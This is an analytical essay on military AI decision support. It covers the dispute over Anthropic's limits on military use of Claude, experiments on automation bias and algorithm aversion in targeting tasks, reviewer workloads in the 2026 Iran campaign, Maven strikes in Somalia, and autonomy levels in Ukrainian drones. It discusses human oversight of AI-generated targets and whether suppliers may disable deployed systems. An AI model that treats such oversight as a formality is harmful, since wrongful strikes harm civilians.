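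The General Assembly discusses military AI more broadly. In December 2024 it asked governments for their views in its first resolution on the subject, and it later arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. The scope of these exchanges includes decision-support systems, but the participants are not negotiating a treaty. The rules that already bind military staff using such software are the general ones on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

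### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove necessary.

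The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces were still using Claude on the first day of the war on Iran, at the end of that month. Using Claude to help identify and rank targets did not cross the company's line, because people still approved the strikes.

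The White House memorandum in June went beyond this one company, directing agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable a military AI system or prevent its use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web observes that under these rules a supplier could not withdraw a model from military use even if it had safety concerns.

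The government's argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander in the middle of an operation cannot rely on software that its maker might switch off. But the maker often knows best where a model fails. A rule could stop makers from interfering during a battle and still let them state beforehand what their product cannot safely do.

Villar criticises Anthropic's line on different grounds. She argues that refusing only fully autonomous use suggests that the person who authorises an attack is the main safeguard, when that person may contribute no more than a "nominal input". People remain free to judge information that software merely displays, but when software generates targets, they receive a finished product without the context they would need to judge it. Having a person approve the result then makes it look more legitimate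 than it is.

Villar's account describes the officer with the green light exactly, but it is less convincing for target-nominating programs in general. Designers can let officers open the original images and see their dates, and commanders can allow time to examine them. Villar writes as if having a program generate targets prevents judgment by itself, but it probably makes judgment easier to skip.

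There are also good reasons to draw the line at full autonomy. A supplier can write "no attack without human approval" into a contract, and both sides will know roughly what it means. A ban on careless approval would require the company to know how long officers study each file, and they do this on secret networks that the company may be unable to see. Even a careless approver can stop approving strikes after hearing that the last one hit a clinic. Approval also puts the approver's name in the records, so investigators have somebody to question.

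Amodei's argument about reliability nevertheless applies to decision-support systems as well as fully autonomous weapons. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 of the errors, their review prevents most of the harm that full autonomy would have caused, and treating the two kinds of system differently is justified. If they catch only five, 95 wrongful attacks go ahead with human approval, and a model too unreliable to fire by itself is also too unreliable to advise those reviewers.

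## How people respond to machine advice

Human approval protects people only if reviewers catch a program's mistakes. Several studies have tried to measure how well people do this in military tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, most people gave up their own judgement when a machine disagreed. In another, soldiers trusted the machine less than they trusted a human analyst.

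### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on water lorries that software has labelled as fuel tankers. If the officer overlooks a school next door because the software raised no alert, that is an error of omission.

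Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice is correct. It can lead to civilian deaths, for instance if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a clinic because the program gave two false warnings the week before. The same officer may accept a wrong target from the program that same day, so reducing one error may leave the other in place.

To tell good judgement from bias or aversion, researchers have to record whether the machine's advice was right as well as whether people followed it. Some of the best-known studies do not report their results that way.

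### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was hidden, so participants could not fully check the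 answer.

Participants gave a first answer, then usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and they decided at random whether its advice was right. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

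Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Cadets failed to follow correct advice 44.4% of the time, and the public 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

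### Why the same errors give 3.9% and 8.3%

Those percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including trials in which the advice was right. About half of the 516 cadet trials, or 258, should have contained wrong advice. The cadets' 20 errors are 7.8% of those trials. For the public, 143 errors in about 796 trials with wrong advice is 18.0%.

Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical analysis that here allowed for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Using only the 870 trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets changed their minds 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These higher figures describe the same behaviour with a different denominator, and they are more useful to an army because they show how often wrong advice changes someone's mind.

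| What participants did | Divided by | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to match wrong advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to match wrong advice | Trials with wrong advice (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Did not switch after right advice | Trials with right advice (about half) | about 89% | about 90% |

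The "rejections" in the bottom row seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the machine agreed. Taken literally, the row would mean that cadets rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is less likely. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and the participant then switched to match it, but the number of trials suggests that cases of agreement stayed in the total. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and four-ninths of the rounds had AI advice, there should be about 524 trials with advice on easier rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis.

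During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, then as a rough estimate, right advice would have confirmed a right answer in about 199 of 258 trials and contradicted a wrong one in about 59. Cadets switched in 29 trials, so they would have rejected right advice in about half the cases where their first answer was wrong. Wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and they switched to it 20 times, or 10%. Aversion would still be the more common error, but by much less than the published counts of 229 and 20 suggest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine.

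People can also miss a machine's error by making the same error themselves. On the same assumptions, cadets' first answers would have been wrong in 59 of the trials with wrong advice, and the advice would have matched those answers. Adding the 20 switches to a wrong answer gives 79 wrong final answers out of 258, or 31%. Reviewers who performed like the cadets would catch about 69 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and they would have made most of the remaining errors even without the machine.

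Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets do better, but they leave the cause open. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted errors in their regression, although the public had scored only 52% in practice, where guessing would give 50%. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality and motivation, and took the test three years later.

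### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They also asked about each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and when they had done badly during practice, which is reasonable if they knew they needed help.

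If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them rely on it more, and only longer training would make them more cautious. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. The estimates also count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance, not error. Few participants were experts, with only 25 answering both quiz questions on AI fully correctly.

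### Random advice on whom to kill

People deferred to machine advice far more often in an experiment where they could not check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight pictures of possible drone targets for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each picture marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been. They then heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

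The robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its opinions were random.

| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss when the robot disagreed with them. The robot's manner made little difference. Participants changed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking, humanlike version disagreed, and 65.1% when the disagreement came from a version that gave its verdict in a text box, which is much more like staff software.

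Participants were more likely to give in when they were unsure of their first answer. They were less willing to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, so the thought of killing made them somewhat more careful.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, though deferring was not foolish from the participants' point of view. Those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. They wrongly assumed that the robot was competent and had no way to test this. An officer is in a similar position if software displays a score without the evidence behind it and nobody reports afterwards whom the strike killed.

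The cadets, who could compare the advice with a picture, gave in to wrong advice in roughly a tenth of disagreements by the calculation above. Being able to check the advice probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks and the people also differed. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not model real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

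### Soldiers who trust software less

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies of military personnel, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli personnel used a detailed replica of a real decision aid for targeting. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than overtrust, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

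Legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it further in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

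Approval rates alone do not show whether people judged well. Suppose participants approve 70% of the strikes that an analyst proposes and 55% of those that software proposes. If the two sources are equally reliable, the difference suggests aversion to the software. But if participants reject the software's right and wrong proposals at the same rate, the error rate among approved strikes stays the same, as it did for the officer with the green light. Extra information that raises approval is useful only if it raises approval of right proposals more than wrong ones.

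The result is hard to reconcile with insiders' accounts of officers in Gaza approving names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. The setting may explain the difference, because volunteers considering imaginary strikes have no commander demanding more targets.

Senior American officers also say their trust is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems in a conjoint experiment, which varied nine features at random so that the effect of each could be estimated separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. Systems that caused the most civilian deaths scored 0.47. International regulation raised trust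 by about 0.1 compared with no regulation.

These officers never had to accept or reject a recommendation. Their answers show what they want from military AI, but someone who sincerely distrusts autonomous weapons may still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift. Self-reports in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, have the same weakness. One participant wrote that a computer program "does not know moral correctness". Nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people seldom describe themselves that way.

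### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

Two American air-defence disasters have become the standard examples of trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little. The first is a better example of too much trust than the second is of too little.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in which the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe made errors, and established army practice favoured the automatic settings. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

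The *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with other information. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that people still had to judge what type of aircraft it was. Aegis therefore gave the crew no identification to overrule, although Kahn and colleagues write in the West Point study that it correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this.

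The Vincennes crew misread correct data. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, they concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. *The Vicennes incident* explores whether they had confused the airliner's computer track number with another aircraft's.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported that the plane was an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from a different plane, because the operator had to move the device's search area by hand to keep it on the airliner. This part of the incident looks more like trusting a machine too much.

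Crowe doubted that the false report that the aircraft was descending determined the captain's decision, but he recommended that the navy consider showing on the main display whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Accurate data are of little use to a crew that has to interpret them under fire.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the army's way of running Patriot favoured the machine, while the navy's way of running Aegis favoured the human. Two disasters cannot show which approach is safer, because that would require knowing how often crews were right to hold their fire and how often they were right to let the system act. But the Patriot case shows that an army can give up much of its human control through training and default settings, without changing the weapon or removing the crew.

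### What the experiments leave out

About half the advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong, and armies would not keep a system that bad. A system that is nearly always right poses a harder problem, because each correct recommendation gives people less reason to check the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

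If a program is right 98% of the time and an officer reviews 50 of its recommendations a day, on average one will be wrong. At five minutes per check, the officer spends more than four hours a day looking for that error and may still miss it. A colleague who approves everything without checking will still be right 98% of the time, and their commander may see no difference between the two officers for weeks.

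The experiments were also too short for habits to form. On average, each cadet had about two easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only one of them. The results therefore show how people treat advice from an unfamiliar system. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes how a habit formed among the operators of a medical machine. The machine often stopped with error messages that explained little, and the operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One of them restarted it several times without realising that it was giving repeated overdoses.

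Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not particularly stressful. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that stress, workload and time limits can increase or reduce automation bias, so stress does not necessarily make people defer to machines.

Orders may influence how people respond to machine advice more than psychology does. A cadet who rejected the algorithm's advice was not disobeying an order. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from the bias of individual operators. Training reviewers better would not fix this, because they would still have to follow the procedures.

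The West Point study did not test for errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A test would need rounds in which the software gives no warning of a real danger, such as civilians entering the area, while participants remain free to act. These errors may be especially common in targeting, where software shows only what it has detected.

Real conditions could also make people more careful than they are in experiments. Officers can ask for another image, consult a lawyer or draw on months of experience with a system's faults, and they know the people on the screen are real.

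### Training and displays

Researchers have tested few remedies on soldiers. The strongest result comes from the Israeli experiments, where explaining the software's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs made users engage critically with the advice and verify it independently.

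One way to reduce overtrust in machine advice is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The software might withhold its advice until the user has considered the problem, or give it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such steps reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals, and suggest trying them in life-or-death decisions.

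The robot study's own results suggest that forming a judgement first is not enough. Every participant had to answer before hearing the robot, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. The cadets also answered first, but they had a picture to check. An officer who must commit to a judgement before seeing the software's label would therefore need to see the images as well.

Telling people how thoroughly an adviser has been tested can affect how much they rely on it. Across human and AI advisers, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested and in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost identically to the two descriptions. The researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "tested" advisers were no better than the others, but Kahn and colleagues still interpret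 the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Soldiers who respond to such descriptions will benefit from honest test results, but a supplier could mislead them by exaggerating.

The evidence for training is suggestive at best, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards to ensure users understand a system's limits, and regular reviews of the rules for using it. They are less confident about reminders. After a series of crashes involving its driver-assistance software, Tesla added more prominent warnings to two million cars in December 2023. Four months later, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the software and the update.

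The more promising measures all take time. If a person spends three minutes on each target, first forming an independent judgement and then comparing it with the software's output, a list of forty targets takes two hours.

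## Speed, volume and the time left for human review

One person spending three minutes on each target would have needed at least 50 hours to review the 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war on Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI-assisted targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that if several people share the work.

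### How many reviewers a campaign needs

If N people review different targets at once, each target can get a review N times as long as the interval between strikes. Twenty-one reviewers working without pause could therefore spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With eight-hour shifts, an army needs 63 people to do this, or 189 if an analyst, a lawyer and a senior officer each spend 30 minutes on every target. The United States had more than 50,000 service members in the Middle East during the war.

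Staff can also do much of the work beforehand. If they prepare 1,000 targets over 180 days, they have to review fewer than six a day. On the day of the attack, a five-minute recheck of every target would take 83 working hours, which four people could finish within the 24 hours. An army that skips the recheck saves little labour and leaves old mistakes in its target list, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

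An army needs more reviewers at busy times than it does on average. If 200 of the 1,000 strikes need a decision in the same hour, it needs 100 reviewers to give each one 30 minutes. A commander who must personally approve every strike has 86 seconds for each, however many analysts have studied the files. Letting junior officers approve strikes allows more time for each decision, but the officers making those decisions have less experience.

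Extra reviewers help least when the target is about to move. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, the review can last ten minutes at most, however many people are on duty. They can divide the checks among themselves, but they can't watch the house next door for an hour to see whether a family comes out.

A fast campaign can still be careful if the army adds reviewers, prepares targets early and keeps to its standards when they conflict with speed.

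### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System, provides the best-known evidence that software can replace targeting staff. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. The older cell handled time-critical targets, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

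The new cell achieved this in exercises, as the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance states. Probasco gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour, and no error rate for either cell. The head counts may not be comparable, because Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff, whereas the 20 are members of the cell. The count also leaves out the companies that built and updated the software.

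The claim has grown as others have repeated it. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but Probasco compared the number of people. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the agency running Maven, said the small team had outperformed the Iraq cell.

A large saving of labour is still plausible. Without Maven, soldiers collect data, ask for permission and match munitions largely by hand. Software can do much of that without taking time away from judgement. But the exercises do not show whether 20 people would notice a wrong target as often as 2,000 would. If 20 people split across three shifts had to handle 1,000 targets a day, they could spend less than ten minutes of work on each, compared with 16 hours for a staff of 2,000.

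Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision. Whitworth described the system as already capable of this rate, but Probasco and C4ISRNET, a defence news site, describe it as a goal. An officer from the corps told C4ISRNET that a "target pass" now takes less than a minute. The term probably refers to handing a target from one part of the force to another, in which case we can infer little from the figure about how long anyone examines the target.

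### The first 38 days in Iran

US Central Command (CENTCOM) has published how many targets it struck in Iran, but not how many people reviewed them. The first-day figure comes from a briefing on 2 March by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the command's count after two days, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives its count after 13 days. Iran Watch's transcript of 31 March includes another total from Caine, and CENTCOM's fact sheet of 6 April gives the last. The final two columns are calculated from these counts.

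| Period | Targets struck by American forces | Average interval | Reviewers on duty to give each target 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 86 seconds | about 21 |
| First 48 hours | more than 1,250 | 2.3 minutes | about 13 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 3.1 minutes | about 10 |
| First 30 days | more than 11,000 | 3.9 minutes | about 8 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | about 7 |

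The first day was much busier than average, and the staff had had the longest to prepare for it. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace at which weapons arrived rather than the speed of target selection.

Staff often had less time to prepare later targets. According to the Department of Defense, 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic, meaning they emerged after the aircraft had taken off. That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes, so three reviewers on duty could on average have spent half an hour on each. But some nights were busier. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth counted 200 dynamic strikes on the night before the 31 March briefing, or one every three minutes if they were spread over ten hours. Even with enough staff, the reviewers of a mobile launcher might have had only minutes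 before it moved. Staff could also have added some of the other 9,000 targets to the list only the day before, rather than preparing them months ahead.

Maven's exact share of this work is unclear. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Hudson links the claim to a Reuters report of 20 March, but the total can hardly have come from there, because Caine's count eleven days later was only a little over 11,000. "Supported" could also mean that Maven found a target, ranked it, or only displayed on a map what a person had found.

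Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He added that AI could cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but did not name the systems. In Iran Watch's transcript of 16 April, he again said that staff used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop". These statements are evidence against the strong form of the claim that human control has declined, in which people no longer approve each attack, but not against the weak form, because an officer who approves a target after five seconds is also in the loop.

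Senior leaders sent mixed messages about standards. On 2 March Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", and at the end of the month he reported that troops wanted "everything faster". In a June memo reported by Breaking Defense, Cooper reminded commanders that obeying the law of armed conflict makes a force more effective. These statements do not show how long officers spent on each target.

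US Central Command may not always be able to reconstruct what its software did. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. A strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. A spokesperson told Airwars that there was no indication AI was involved, and then that there was "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they do not cover the technology used to select the target.

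### Somalia before and after Maven

The longest comparison of strikes with and without Maven comes from Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, using Airwars' records. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures from the version in The Intercept:

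| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60.

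The rise in harm per strike, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is also uncertain. The difference is six percentage points, with a standard error of more than five, so chance alone could easily produce it.

Policy changed at the same time as the technology. Before 2017, American forces needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened these rules. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that such factors contributed.

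The timing suggests that the policy mattered more than Maven at first. Strikes surged in April 2017, according to an Amnesty International count in an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Maven arrived eight months later, so it cannot explain that surge. Amnesty counted 34 strikes between Trump's declaration and the end of 2017, and 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia. Both counts work out to nearly four a month. The rate then tripled, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to this later increase as the software improved.

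The new rules were also in force for the last eight months of Shabibi's "before" period, when a large share of that period's strikes took place. Comparing those eight months with the following year would better separate the effect of the software from that of the rules, but it would leave even fewer strikes to analyse.

Civilian deaths in Somalia are also hard to count. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the earlier and later records may not be equally complete. The Intercept (2020) reported that the American military had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids, although internal military documents listed allegations that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

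Shabibi rightly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But looser rules could have hidden an improvement, and they could also have caused the whole deterioration. Palantir replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny relays it, includes no figures.

American forces carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). These more recent strikes will not easily settle the matter, because the responsible command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

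### What armies do with the time they save

Supporters of decision-support software argue that faster analysis gives people more time for care. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a building was a school. But Branka Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgement risks becoming a procedure if recommendations arrive faster than people can question them and commanders measure success by speed and scale.

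Both can be right, because the same software can produce either result. Suppose a staff has 90 hours of labour a day. By hand, each target takes four hours to prepare and 30 minutes to review, so the staff can handle 20. Software then cuts preparation to 30 minutes. In this invented example, one proposed target in ten is wrong, and longer reviews catch more of the errors:

| | Targets a day | Review time for each | Wrong targets caught | Wrong strikes a day |
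|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 30 minutes | 70% | 0.6 |
| Software, same number of targets | 20 | 4 hours | 90% | 0.2 |
| Software, same review time | 90 | 30 minutes | 70% | 2.7 |
| Software, more targets still | 150 | 6 minutes | 30% | 10.5 |

If the commander keeps the number of targets at 20, wrong strikes fall by two-thirds. If the staff reviews 90 targets as carefully as before, the error rate stays the same, but the staff makes more than four times as many mistakes in total. At 150 targets, the reviews also get worse. Whoever decides how many targets the staff must produce is choosing among these outcomes.

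The public evidence suggests that armies mostly use the time they save for more targets. Netanyahu reportedly asked why the Israeli air force had not struck 5,000 targets in two days, and the American army defines its goal for Maven as a number of decisions per hour. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. However, neither Netanyahu's question nor the Maven goal shows how long each review took.

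### Records that could settle the question

An army could find out how much time reviewers spend on each target by recording when each reviewer opened the file, which images they looked at, and when they approved or refused the target. It would also need to record how many people were on duty, how old the evidence was, and whether software had proposed the target. Maven already carries requests from analysts to commanders and then to firing units, so it probably stores some of these times.

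The most useful comparison would be between busy and quiet hours in the same headquarters, under the same rules. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each target on quiet nights and two minutes on busy ones, and missed more errors on the busy nights, then the faster pace was impairing their judgement. If they took as long on busy nights as on quiet ones because the headquarters had called in more staff, it was not. Refusal rates alone would be ambiguous, since officers may refuse fewer targets because they are tired or because the list has improved. Investigators would need to check a random sample of approved and refused targets afterwards to find out which explanation was right.

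An army could measure the software's own effect by introducing it in some headquarters several months before others and keeping the rules of engagement the same everywhere. This would avoid the main problem with the Somalia comparison. Investigators would compare both the number of wrongful strikes and the share of all strikes that were wrongful, because a system can make each attack safer but still increase civilian deaths if it leads to more attacks.

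Some of the labelling this requires already exists. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If that notice stayed attached to a target until the strike, a spokesperson asked about a case like Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's could check whether such intelligence had been used.

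## Target recognition inside the weapon

Engineers have begun to put recognition software in drones themselves, so that a drone can finish an attack without its pilot and, in some designs, choose the target as well. A headquarters that needs more time to review targets can sometimes call in more staff, but a drone flying at 72 kilometres per hour covers its last 300 metres in 15 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for review.

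Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025), based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that AI helped drones navigate, recognise objects and fly the final approach, while people still decided what to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year.

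The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and that both had turned instead to drones steered through fibre-optic cables. Both armies have since made some kinds of AI guidance routine, but others remain rare or unproven.

### Which decision moves to the drone

Suppose a Ukrainian crew is hunting army lorries on a supply road. In the simplest arrangement, manual steering, a pilot finds a lorry on the drone's live video and flies the drone into it, and software plays no part in recognising the target.

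With lock-on, the pilot still finds the target and marks it on the screen, but the drone then steers itself to impact, which is called terminal guidance. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck, and the software took over the flying. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still adjust the course slightly if the radio link holds.

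Some drones also propose targets. The software searches the video and draws boxes around objects, and the pilot confirms one, so the pilot chooses mainly among things the software has found. One enthusiast quoted by Radio Svoboda said that the AI marks a target from a kilometre away that "you might not even see". A pilot who confirms a target they cannot make out knows little more than the officer with the green light. The recogniser from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, labels civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so a box on the screen does not mean that an attack would be lawful.

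In an independent search, the crew gives the drone an area and a target profile, and the drone attacks whatever fits the profile without anyone choosing the individual target.

| Arrangement | Who finds the lorry | Who chooses it | Who steers at the end | When the drone can do without its link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Never |
| Lock-on | Pilot | Pilot | Drone | After the pilot marks the lorry |
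| Proposed targets | Drone | Pilot | Usually the drone | After the pilot confirms |
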